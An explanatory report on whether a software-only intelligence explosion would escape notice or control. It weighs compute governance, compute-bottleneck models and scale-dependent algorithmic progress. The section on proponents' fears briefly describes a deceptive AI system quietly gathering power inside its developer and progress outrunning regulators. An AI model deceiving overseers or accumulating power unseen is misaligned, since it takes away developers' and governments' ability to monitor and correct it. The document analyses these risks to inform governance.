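# Reasons a software-only intelligence explosion may stay visible or slow enough to govern

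## What is a software-only intelligence explosion, and why might it escape notice and control?

A software-only intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems improve the algorithms and data used to build AI, the improved systems do the next round of research faster, and progress keeps speeding up while the stock of computer chips stays the same. The broader idea dates from 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to outdo any person at every intellectual task would also outdo people at designing machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". The software-only version particularly worries writers on AI policy because it could happen without anyone building or buying anything physical.

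In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish the software loop from two slower ones, in which AI designs better chips and AI-run robots build more of them. New chip technology takes many months to spread through a large stock of chips, and a new chip factory takes years to build. The main delay in the software loop is training a new top model, which they estimate takes about three months. Improvements made after training take much less time. If a runaway feedback loop in AI research does start, it is therefore most likely to start in software.

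### How the loop works

Suppose a company has a fixed number of chips and a few thousand researchers, and its AI systems become good enough to take over some of the researchers' work, such as writing code, running experiments and suggesting what to try next. Some of that work yields better algorithms. A better algorithm may let the company run a model of the same ability on fewer chips, and so run more copies of it, or get a more capable model from the same amount of training. Either way, the company's research workforce has in effect grown without the company hiring anyone or buying anything. The larger workforce finds further improvements, and the cycle repeats.

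Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate how large that workforce could be. They calculate that OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate roughly 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of words, a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, a researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or 2 million to 200 million if the estimate is off by a factor of ten either way. Frontier companies now employ thousands. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems will cost about as much to run as today's and that every token goes to research, with none left for paying customers. It also covers only thinking and coding, not the chips needed for experiments.

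The same authors list frictions that could slow or stop the loop. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Experiments need compute, and training needs data. Some tasks may be hard to automate, and a long training run takes months no matter how capable the researchers or AI systems are.

### From partial automation to explosion

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from treating several different conditions as one. Researchers at METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, point out that some writers use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from a model's abilities to the next model's quality, while others keep it for growth that needs no people. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) avoids the phrase as a technical term and defines the conditions separately.

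AI research is already partly automated. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase as of May 2026, while people still chose most of the problems to work on. This does not make research five times faster, because the parts of the job that have not been sped up limit the overall pace. Human review of code has become one such bottleneck at Anthropic.

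Full automation means that AI systems do all of the research work. Cunningham and colleagues define a slightly different threshold, at which AI can make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers for the same cost. A company could cross that threshold and still have people doing some of the research, because of regulation or because it is slow to reorganise. Full automation would probably bring a jump in the speed of progress, but the speed may not keep rising. Davidson and colleagues note that progress could slow down again after the jump if the loop is too weak.

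Self-sustaining acceleration is progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as staff or chips. Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition for it. Suppose that a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the flow of new improvements by e%. If e is above 1, the growth rate climbs. If e equals 1, growth is steady, and below 1 it fades. In their baseline model e has two parts:

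e = d + (a × b)

Here d is the direct effect of past discoveries on the next ones, a is how strongly efficiency raises AI capabilities, and b is how strongly those capabilities raise research output. With invented values of 0.5 for d, 1 for a and 0.4 for b, e is 0.9 and the loop dies out. If b is 0.7 instead, e is 1.2, which is enough for acceleration. Because a and b multiply, a low value for either one weakens the whole loop, even if the other is high. Other writers express a similar threshold through a returns parameter, r, which must exceed 1. These values can all change over time, so an acceleration can begin and then die out.

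The last condition is the explosion itself. Cunningham and colleagues use the strict mathematical sense, in which capabilities go to infinity in finite time. Chan and colleagues mean a speed-up that compresses years of advances into months or less. They treat self-sustaining acceleration as necessary for this, but it is not sufficient, since progress could accelerate gently or only briefly. Davidson and colleagues use the word more loosely still and would accept one very large jump in speed with no further acceleration. The looser usage has some merit for regulators, because a permanent tenfold jump in speed would be hard to keep up with whatever the value of e.

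### Why regulators look to chips

Compute governance, the use of control over computing hardware to oversee AI, starts from the fact that chips are physical objects, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm, a dataset or a trained model. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) give four reasons why this approach might work in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Outsiders can detect large-scale AI because it needs thousands of specialised chips in data centres that use a lot of power. Sellers can refuse to supply a buyer. Officials can measure and report quantities of compute. A few firms dominate key steps in making the chips. A government that tracks chips could therefore learn who can build advanced AI, influence who gets to, and enforce rules against reckless projects.

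*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a strict form of compute governance in which states would ban training runs above a set amount of compute, gather all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, and track new chips from the factory onward.

A software-only loop would undermine such a scheme in two ways. First, if progress speeds up on chips that the company already owns, there is no surge of orders or new data centre for anyone to notice. Second, the limits themselves would weaken, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for any given capability. Barnett cites estimates that this requirement falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A model that needs 100,000 chips to train would need only 1,000 after a little over four years at the low rate, or a little over one year at the high rate. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*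 (2025) explains that automated research could steepen this decline, so inspectors would have to watch more and more of the world's chips to catch training at a given level of capability.

How badly this damages compute governance depends on what inspectors monitor. Anthropic judges that developers could hide training runs far more easily than states can hide missile silos, which seems to contradict Sastry and colleagues on how detectable large-scale AI is. They can both be right, because a data centre is hard to hide but different kinds of computation look much alike from outside. A company that automates its research still uses chips in a known building, and inspectors who could see the workloads might recognise what the chips were doing. Barnett accepts that this is possible in principle but fears it could be prohibitively difficult. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000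 chips, while running the finished model takes only a few. The loop therefore largely defeats chip counting, but it is much less certain to defeat monitoring of how chips are used.

### The fear, as its proponents state it

The fullest early account of how such an explosion might escape notice is *AI Behind Closed Doors*, by Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. It starts from the fact that the most advanced systems exist first inside the companies that make them. For a decade, outsiders could follow progress by trying each new model as it came out. But a company whose models do valuable research might keep the best ones to itself, because their work could be worth more than sales and a release would help competitors. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for such a shift is thin. For instance, OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six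 months, but then released it.

Stix and colleagues then consider a loop in which each new AI system replaces its predecessor in the research pipeline as soon as it is better, leaving little time to test it. A company could reach an explosion this way almost entirely through software, without the hardware purchases that had served outsiders as a signal, so the process "may not produce any externally visible warning shots". Regulators would fall behind because they tend to write rules slowly and after the event. Stix and colleagues most fear that a deceptive AI system gathers power within the company unnoticed, or that a small group of people uses the company's AI to do the same within a country.

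To illustrate the speed, they start from an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year and suppose that automated research raises the yearly factor to nine. A year's progress at the old pace then takes six months. This is a single jump in the growth rate, which then stays constant. Growth becomes a runaway only when they also suppose that each successive system raises the rate again, and for that step they rely on other writers' models.

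Chan and colleagues made a more guarded case in September 2026, in a paper hosted by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. Chan's co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, so people inside the companies share the concern. They write that "substantial automation could occur without external visibility". This is a weaker claim than Apollo's, because a company might automate its research in private and still be unable to hide the consequences. They say more firmly that progress in an explosion would outpace normal policymaking, and that governments would need to prepare beforehand. They also accept that AI might become superhuman in a few fields, such as mathematics, long before it did so in general, which would give society more time.

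### Visible to whom, and slow compared with what?

The fear contains two separate escapes, one from notice and one from control, and an acceleration could manage either without the other.

Whether a software-only intelligence explosion is visible depends on who is looking. The public sees released products, published test results and news reports. Rival developers see all of that and understand it better, and they also hire each other's staff and compete for the same chips. A government may have inspectors, legal powers to demand documents, and intelligence agencies. These groups may not share what they know. A rival that spots an acceleration has commercial reasons to keep quiet and copy it, and a government might learn of one in confidence while the public hears nothing. For control, the government's knowledge matters most, and the public and rivals matter largely because the government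 might learn from them.

A single new model shows only one level of capability, possibly one that the company reached months earlier. Detecting an acceleration takes a series of measurements, and people can interpret the same series differently. At a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), experts could not agree on whether AI progress was more likely to accelerate or to level off. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* traces the disagreement to different assumptions about how AI research works, which new data might not settle. Even a government with full access could argue for months about what its figures meant.

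"Slow enough to govern" means that the acceleration takes longer than the response time, which is how long an outside body needs to become able to act after learning of the acceleration. The response time begins only when someone able to act notices, so late notice can lead to a loss of control. Control remains possible if noticing and responding together take less time than the deadline allows, where the deadline is the point after which outside action would come too late. Suppose that the deadline is 18 months after the acceleration starts and the response time is 12 months. Notice in month 3 leaves three months to spare, while notice in month 8 comes two months too late, even though the acceleration is no faster. In practice, nobody knows the deadline, and Barnett warns that it may be impossible to tell when a point of no return is near.

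### The counterarguments and what they rest on

Several arguments suggest that a software-only intelligence explosion would not escape notice, control, or both. AI systems doing research need chips for their experiments, so millions of them sharing a fixed stock might spend most of their time waiting. Many better algorithms may help only in larger training runs, in which case a company that never enlarged its runs would run out of gains. A developer that hit either limit would have to find more chips in a market with few sellers. Even without these limits, the feedback loop of AI improving AI might take many months to speed up. A rough calibration by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that the loop may still be too weak to sustain itself, though they find it is getting stronger. Competitors close behind might notice a sudden advance or match it. Thousands of employees would know something,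 and some of them might talk. Far more capable AI ought to also show up in products, revenue and share prices.

These arguments depend on one another. A compute limit slows the loop whether or not anyone is watching, but it helps visibility only if the developer buys the missing chips openly. If the developer can take them from its own customer services instead, the loop is still delayed, but outsiders get no warning from chip purchases. The argument from chip purchases, in turn, works only if a compute limit exists. Leaks and market signals do not depend on chips. They depend on time, because a worried employee needs a while to decide to speak and a product needs a while to reach buyers. They also depend on the company still needing its staff and still wanting to sell its best models.

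The arguments are therefore not independent safeguards. If experiments turned out to need little compute, the loop would run faster and without the chip orders, and employees, rivals and markets would have less time to reveal it.

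## Would AI research stall without more compute for experiments?

Researchers usually have to test a change to an AI model to find out whether it improves the model. They train one model with the change and one without it, then compare the two, which takes chips and time. Automating the researchers does not add chips, so in a workforce of millions of automated researchers, most would lack the chips to test their ideas.

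People who expect a software-only intelligence explosion can reply that better researchers need fewer experiments. They choose experiments more carefully, stop failing runs early and write code that uses chips more efficiently. Sceptics answer that these savings run out, while good ideas keep getting harder to find. Each improvement would then take more experiments than the last, and a company with a fixed stock of chips would slow down. Tom Davidson sets out this exchange in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He considers compute bottlenecks the best objection to a software-only explosion, but is ultimately not convinced by it.

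Companies' spending gives the objection some support. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how much of three developers' research compute spending went to the final training runs of released models. The share was about 10% at OpenAI, 23% at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, the last two being smaller Chinese companies. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Developers probably wouldn't spend so much on exploration if they could do without it. But they made those choices while good researchers were scarce and expensive, and a company with millions of AI researchers might spend more time thinking and run fewer experiments.

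### A formula with a ceiling

How far thinking can replace testing is a question about substitution, and economists have a standard formula for it, the production function with constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

Y = [a K^rho + (1 − a) L^rho]^(1/rho)

K is experiment compute, L is cognitive labour from people or AI systems, and Y is the pace of software progress. All three equal 1 today. The weight a, between 0 and 1, measures how much compute matters today. It is unrelated to the a in the earlier condition for self-sustaining acceleration. The exponent rho measures how easily compute and labour can replace each other. It is related to the elasticity of substitution, sigma, by rho = 1 − 1/sigma.

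If sigma is above 1, rho is positive, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If sigma is exactly 1, rho is 0 and the formula becomes K^a × L^(1−a), which economists call Cobb-Douglas. More labour then always helps, but each addition helps less. If sigma is below 1, rho is negative and the inputs are complements, so with a fixed amount of compute, output has a ceiling no matter how much labour is added.

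A very large number raised to a negative power is close to zero, so the second term in the bracket approaches zero as L grows without limit. This leaves [a K^rho]^(1/rho), which simplifies to a^(1/rho) × K. With a at 0.5, K at 1 and rho at −0.4, the ceiling is 0.5^(−2.5), or about 5.7 times today's pace of progress, no matter how many AI researchers are added or how capable they are.

The table gives the pace of progress, as a multiple of today's, for a equal to 0.5 and a fixed stock of chips.

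| Cognitive labour (today = 1) | rho = −0.4 | rho = −0.2 | rho = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 3.9 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 100,000 | 5.5 | 20 | 316 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | No ceiling |

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, which would be 4,000 times today's labour if the human staff is 5,000. Progress would then speed up about 5 times at a rho of −0.4, 13 times at −0.2 and 63 times at 0. The same company with the same chips could therefore see anything from moderately faster research to an upheaval, depending on the value of rho, which nobody has measured well.

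Even the lowest of these ceilings would allow software progress at 5.7 times today's pace, so a company would make a year's worth of progress in about nine weeks. If it could hold that pace, it would make more than five years' worth of progress before an outside body that took 12 months to respond had acted. It probably could not hold that pace for long, because ideas get harder to find and the research effort could no longer grow to compensate. A compute limit of this strength would therefore stop a runaway, but governments would still face a very fast start.

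The formula sets its ceilings too high in one respect, because it leaves out the chips that AI researchers run on. A company that gives them half of its experiment chips cuts K to 0.5, which halves every ceiling in the table. Developers have already begun to shift chips this way. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's July 2026 report that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. They think this spending is probably still small compared with what developers spend on staff and experiments.

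Davidson sets a, the weight on compute, at 0.5 and treats it as less important than rho, but the ceilings depend heavily on it. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company spends its money efficiently, the weight on each input equals that input's share of the research budget. They cite an estimate that about a third of the cost of training models went on researchers' salaries. If compute accounted for the other two-thirds, a would be about 0.67, and the ceilings would fall from 5.7 to 2.8 at a rho of −0.4 and from 32 to 7.6 at −0.2. Two people who agreed on rho could therefore still disagree by a factor of four about the top speed. These figures are only illustrations, because the salary estimate covers the development of finished models and not research alone.

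### A number borrowed from factories

*Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, by the research group Epoch AI, used this kind of reasoning to argue against a software-only explosion. No good estimate of sigma for AI research existed, so Epoch AI used one from American manufacturing, where the economists Oberfield and Raval had estimated in 2014 that sigma between labour and capital is 0.7, which makes rho about −0.43. Epoch AI argued that complementarity this strong would make the loop fizzle out before software efficiency had improved tenfold.

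Epoch AI gave no derivation, and Davidson was unsure where the claim came from. The table suggests one possible explanation. If a tenfold gain in efficiency lets a company run ten times as many AI researchers, the pace at a rho of −0.4 rises to 2.4 times its starting level, and even unlimited labour could then raise it only by a further factor of 2.3. Progress would continue after that point, but it would largely have stopped accelerating.

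Epoch AI also found that, among the fields of software its researchers had studied, AI had both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest progress in algorithms, each at roughly three to four times a year. An earlier article, *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, had noted the same link between hardware and software, and warned that a model with researchers as its only input would overstate the case for an explosion. The link suggests that progress in algorithms depends on experimental compute, but it may also arise because fields making fast progress attract investment, which buys more chips. Epoch AI accepted that the pattern could not show how far experiments and researchers complement each other.

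Epoch AI's other evidence was that decades of labour-saving tools for scientists, and lately AI coding assistants, had produced no explosion in research. That was a fair point in early 2025, but it carries less weight now that Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, because the effects of automation can't be tested until much of the work has been automated. Epoch AI also admitted that its evidence was of low quality and that AI research might have a sigma of 1 or more, but it still concluded that a software-only explosion should be considered unlikely by default.

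### Smarter workers and other ways round

Davidson accepts that the manufacturing estimates should carry some weight, but he thinks they exaggerate the problem for AI. His simplest objection is that they typically come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, whereas an intelligence explosion would multiply labour by thousands or more. The choice of rho hardly matters at a factor of two, since doubling labour raises the pace of research to 1.38 times its original level if rho is −0.4 and to 1.41 times if rho is 0. The two values give clearly different predictions only for much larger increases in labour, which nobody has observed. This is a good reason to distrust the manufacturing estimates, but it doesn't suggest that the true rho is higher, because substitution could just as well get harder once the easy replacements are used up.

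The compute limit may loosen over time. Studies of long periods tend to find values of rho closer to 0 than studies of short ones, and Davidson borrows an explanation from the economist Charles Jones. A sudden influx of workers is of little use to a factory laid out for fewer people, but over the years firms invent ways of working that suit the inputs they have. Davidson expects fast-thinking AI systems to manage this reorganisation in days or weeks. But some of the new methods would themselves need testing. A company that wanted to rely on small experiments would first have to run some large ones to find out which small experiments predict results at large scale.

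The manufacturing studies also measure the number of workers but not their ability. In an intelligence explosion, the AI researchers would become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. Davidson mentions a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times faster. If they are right, human talent alone could produce the largest speed-up that a rho of −0.4 allows for any level of intelligence, which makes that value look too low. But eight guesses are weak evidence, and the respondents had a professional interest in the value of talent.

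CES also assumes that research is only as strong as its scarcest input. Davidson suggests that the reverse may be true, because a company can pursue several routes to better AI and needs only one of them to avoid the compute limit. It might learn from small experiments, design much more informative experiments, have its models generate training data, or build better scaffolding, the software around a finished model that lets it use tools and work in steps. But the routes that need little extra compute may offer only limited gains. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that run calculations on a chip. If a kernel already uses half of the chip's capacity, improving it can at most double its speed. They expect AI to produce bursts of progress in the parts of research where it helps most, which then stall unless it also speeds up the other parts.

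Davidson bases his estimate mainly on a judgement about top speeds. After talking with AI researchers about what unlimited cognitive labour could do, he finds a top speed below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. He therefore places rho most likely between −0.2 and 0. He concedes that a sceptic could accept a low top speed, and the argument does not rebut that view. The range also depends on setting a at 0.5. With a weight of two-thirds on compute, a rho of −0.2 gives a top speed of 7.6, which is below the 10 he judges to be the plausible minimum.

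Davidson argues that the exact value within his range makes little difference until labour has grown about 100,000-fold, so compute would slow an explosion only in its later stages. The table is less clear-cut. With a thousand times today's labour, progress would be 10 times as fast as today at one end of his range and 32 times as fast at the other. A year of today's progress would take about five weeks in the first case and under two in the second, which would matter to a government trying to keep up.

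Davidson puts the chance of an explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10–40%. He defines an explosion as at least a 100,000-fold growth in effective training compute in less than a year, without additional hardware. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of recent algorithmic progress from about threefold to tenfold a year. At that pace, a 100,000-fold gain would take between five and ten and a half years. If a is 0.5 and rho is −0.4, ten and a half years of progress cannot fit into one year, and five years barely can, even with an almost unlimited workforce. If rho is −0.2, a thousandfold increase in labour is about enough for either. Both calculations ignore the growing difficulty of finding ideas, which would raise the bar further. The outcome changes within the range of rho that Davidson and his critics dispute, so his wide range of probabilities is understandable.

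### Do the experiments have to be large?

The table holds K fixed because the chips are fixed. But researchers need experiments, and better algorithms let them run more experiments on the same chips. If an improvement halves the compute it takes to train a model of a given ability, they can run twice as many tests on models of that ability. Davidson argues that this undermines the whole objection, since neither input would stay fixed while the loop was running.

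The algebra supports him. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, model the growth of algorithmic quality, A, as

rate of improvement in A = theta × A^phi × F(K, L)^lambda

F is the CES formula and theta is a constant. Phi captures whether past progress makes further progress easier or harder, and lambda, which is at most 1, allows for the waste when many researchers work in parallel. Once AI systems can replace researchers, L grows in step with A, because better algorithms let the company run more copies. Explosive growth then depends on sigma:

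- If sigma is above 1, it requires phi + lambda to exceed 1.
- If sigma equals 1, it requires phi + (1 − a) × lambda to exceed 1.
- If sigma is below 1, it requires phi alone to exceed 1.

Suppose that phi is 0.5, lambda is 0.7 and a is 0.5, all invented values. The three sums are then 1.2 for sigma above 1, 0.85 for sigma equal to 1 and 0.5 for sigma below 1. Only the first sum exceeds 1, so the loop explodes only if sigma is above 1. When sigma is below 1, research effort reaches a ceiling that extra labour can't raise. An explosion would then need a phi above 1, in which case a fixed team of human researchers could have set one off without help from AI. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

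Suppose experiments need less compute as algorithms improve, so that K also grows in proportion to A. Doubling both inputs doubles F whatever the value of sigma, so the condition becomes phi + lambda > 1 in every case and no longer depends on the compute limit.

A sceptic can rescue the objection by being more particular about the experiments. A technique that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, so perhaps the tests that matter are near-frontier experiments, whose size is a substantial fraction of the largest training runs. Better algorithms stretch the compute for those tests and the compute for the largest run equally, which leaves the number of such tests where it was. Whitfill and Wu write that number as

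E = x × (research compute ÷ training compute)

where x measures how well researchers can extrapolate from small runs. If a test at a thousandth of full size reliably predicts the full-size result, x is 1,000. A constant x makes no difference to whether the loop explodes, however large it is. A rising x would make a difference, because E could then grow on a fixed stock of chips. The disagreement therefore comes down to whether AI researchers would keep getting better at predicting large runs from small ones.

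Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated the compute used to develop 36 innovations in the pretraining of Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Pretraining is the first stage of training a language model. By his estimates, developers could have produced half of these innovations with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, or with no more than eight high-end chips. However, among the innovations that took significant resources, the compute required doubled every year. Counting innovations also gives minor ones the same weight as major ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that growing compute may explain most algorithmic progress, and if so, some innovations may owe their value to large training runs. Barnett's data are strong evidence that some useful experiments are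 small, but they don't show whether small experiments would be enough to keep research from stalling.

### Two estimates from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu also tried to replace the manufacturing figure with a direct estimate of sigma for AI research. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to study how the companies responded to prices. Compute became far cheaper relative to researchers in that period. Compute per employee would have risen a lot if companies could easily swap one for the other, and little if they needed the two in fixed proportions. If companies minimise their costs, sigma is the percentage by which research compute per employee rises when wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute.

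Whitfill and Wu estimated sigma at 2.58 when they used research compute as the input. Compute and labour would then be strong substitutes, and an explosion would be possible if phi + lambda exceeded 1. When they used near-frontier experiments as the input instead, the estimate was −0.10. Sigma cannot be negative in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If sigma were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra near-frontier experiments. Adding twice the larger of the two reported standard errors would raise the estimate to only about 0.74, which is close to the manufacturing figure.

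The two results differ because they make different assumptions about what the companies were buying when they bought compute. Spending on compute grew faster than spending on wages. If the companies were buying calculations, they were replacing people with something that was getting cheaper. But the largest training runs were growing faster than calculations were getting cheaper, so the price of a near-frontier experiment rose, and rose faster than wages. If the companies were buying those experiments, they were spending a growing share of their budget on something that was getting more expensive, as people do when they cannot replace it.

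Whitfill and Wu repeated the exercise with different samples and methods. The table shows some of the resulting estimates of sigma.

| Sample or method | Input: research compute | Input: near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

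The paper describes its results as qualitatively similar throughout, but the estimates of sigma in the first column are less certain than that suggests. From 2020 onwards, the period most like the present, the margin of error easily includes values below 1. When compute prices are calculated differently, the estimate falls below 1, which changes the condition for an explosion. A sigma of 0.89 corresponds to a rho of about −0.12, which is within Davidson's range. With a at 0.5, this gives a ceiling of more than 300 times today's pace, which is too high to matter until late in the process.

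The near-frontier column has a worse problem, although it looks steadier. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent one dollar on research compute in 2024 for every three on training, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. The number of near-frontier experiments depends only on this ratio, so it never changes in their data. The data therefore can't be used to estimate how companies trade experiments against staff. The resulting estimate largely reflects how headcount moved with prices and the size of training runs. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that it could be badly wrong for this reason.

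The ratio is doubtful even for the one company and year it came from. Epoch AI notes that nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates research from training. It also thinks the reported $1 billion for research is only part of the total, because OpenAI was spreading the cost over several years, and estimates the full amount for 2024 at about $2 billion. Whitfill and Wu's figures for training compute come from a database of notable models. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI's other research computing cost about nine times as much as the final runs of its released models. The multiple was a little over three at MiniMax and seven at Z.ai. A constant error would cancel out when comparing one year with another, but a ratio that changed over time would distort both columns, and the companies have not published the figures needed to detect a change.

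Davidson also makes a historical argument that does not depend on these data. Over the past ten years the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments. If these experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it did not. This is strong evidence against a sigma of zero, since with perfect complements a shrinking supply of experiments would have slowed progress no matter how many people joined the field. It is weaker evidence against a sigma of, say, 0.7, because developers hired very quickly over the same period, and the extra people could have made up for a moderate shortage of experiments. The leading companies may also have kept up their own supply of large experiments by spending more, even as the world's total fell.

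So neither estimate of sigma, 2.58 or zero, is a safe basis for a forecast. The estimate of 2.58 assumes a tiny experiment can fully substitute for a large one, while the estimate of zero relies on an invented constant and fits poorly with the past decade. A sigma somewhat below 1, which implies a moderate limit, fits both the heavy spending on experiments and the steady progress, but so would a sigma of 1. The evidence is not yet enough to tell whether limited compute would slow an explosion in its first months or hardly matter.

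### Experiments on the experiments

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 findings inconclusive and propose collecting better evidence inside the companies. A developer could randomly vary how much staff and experiment compute each research team gets, then compare the teams' progress. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials of their own. Because such trials are expensive, Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying AI labour instead of human labour. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

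If managers in a survey replied that doubling their researchers would not speed up research without more compute, sigma would be close to zero. But the survey could not settle the dispute between Davidson and Epoch AI, because their values of rho imply speed-ups from a doubling of labour that differ by only two or three percent, too little for any manager to judge. For a hundredfold increase in labour, the predicted speed-ups are 3.9, 6 and 10, which a rough measurement could distinguish. No company could hire a hundred times as many people for a trial, but a company with capable research agents could run a hundred times as many of them for one team, keep the team's experiment budget fixed, and measure how much faster the team advanced.

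The near-frontier version is harder to test because the trial would have to vary the number of large runs, which only companies with frontier-scale compute could do. They would also have to check whether their AI researchers were getting better at predicting the results of large runs from small ones, since a rising x would remove the limit. As recently as October 2026, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* left a full account of compute's roles in AI research to future work, while allowing that experiment compute could be a strong complement to labour. Without running trials, developers could publish how much they spend on experiments in each area of research and how that changes over time, as Cunningham and colleagues ask. The assumed one-to-three ratio could then at least be replaced with a measured one.

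## Do better algorithms pay off only in larger training runs?

Limited compute could hold back the loop even if experiments needed little of it. Researchers might discover a better algorithm on a few chips but get most of its benefit only by using it in a very large training run.

The main evidence that past progress worked this way comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which Hans Gundlach and colleagues published in November 2025 and revised a year later. They tried to explain a 2024 estimate that the training compute needed for a given level of performance fell 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In small models, the known innovations accounted for less than a hundredth of that reduction.

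### Taking a language model apart

Gundlach and colleagues trained a small modern language model, then retrained it several times, each time replacing one innovation with an older method. They measured how much more compute each altered version needed to reach the same loss, a score for how badly a model predicts text. The version with an older way of encoding word order needed 44% more compute. The version with an older optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the model during training, needed 67% more. Several other changes made less difference.

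The gains also overlapped. Based on the separate results, reversing four innovations together should have raised the compute requirement by a factor of 3.55, but it rose by a factor of only 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than in the Model T because the other parts don't suit it. Together, all the innovations they tested made small models 7.9 times as efficient as the kind of model available in 2012. Including other studies' estimates for innovations they could not test, such as better training data, brought the total to about 76 times.

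They then trained models of increasing size using two designs, the LSTM and the Transformer. The LSTM, which was standard until about 2017, is a recurrent network that reads text one piece at a time. The Transformer, which underlies today's language models, processes a whole passage at once. The Transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run.

### How a small advantage grows

As training runs get larger, loss falls towards a floor that no model can go below, because text is partly unpredictable. The remaining gap shrinks roughly as

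gap = k × C^(−alpha)

where C is training compute, k is a constant and alpha is the scaling exponent. Gundlach and colleagues measured an alpha of 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for Transformers. Ten times the compute therefore shrinks the gap by 14% with an LSTM and 19% with a Transformer.

The effect of that small difference grows with the size of the run. Suppose an old method and a new one have these two exponents and do equally well in a small run, whose size we call 1. To match the new method at size C, the old method needs a run of size C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39.

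| Size of run with the new method | Compute the old method needs to match it | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | None |
| 10 | 24 | 2.4 times |
| 1,000 | 15,000 | 15 times |
| 1 million | 210 million | 210 times |
| 1 billion | 3.1 trillion | 3,100 times |

A researcher who compared the methods only at size 1 would see no reason to switch. A company whose runs stayed at size 1,000 would gain a factor of 15 from the new method, then need another discovery to progress further.

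The other change whose benefit grew with scale was a correction to how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training text. Under a rule that OpenAI researchers published in 2020, a developer with 100 times the compute would make the model 29 times larger and use only 3.5 times as much text. DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022 implied a model about 8 times larger and 12.5 times as much text. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) suggests that the error lasted so long partly because it did little harm until runs became huge, and partly because finding it took many expensive runs. If so, some algorithms that help more at scale are also expensive to discover, and a company short of compute would have trouble both finding them and benefiting from them.

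Gundlach and colleagues estimate, by extrapolating to 2023 training budgets, that the switch to Transformers made training 352 times as efficient and the Chinchilla correction a further 3.7 times. Everything else they counted added a factor of 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. Because the gains multiply, their shares are measured on a logarithmic scale, where the two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total.

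The total is very uncertain. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI's February 2026 review of the evidence, Anson Ho objects that the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude of compute. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction gives totals from 485 to 35,860, even when the curve still has to fit the experimental results at one point. Better-tuned LSTMs might also narrow the difference, since few researchers have studied how best to scale them up. The finding that two changes account for most of the gain is more robust and held in all of these tests.

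Gundlach and colleagues' estimate may even be too low, because they assume that the mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the model works on each piece of text, gives a fixed twofold gain. Tillman (2026), in Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, cites two studies in which that gain keeps growing with compute. The studies disagree about its size, as one finds a 7-fold gain and the other finds a 20-fold gain at a smaller scale.

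### Progress without discoveries

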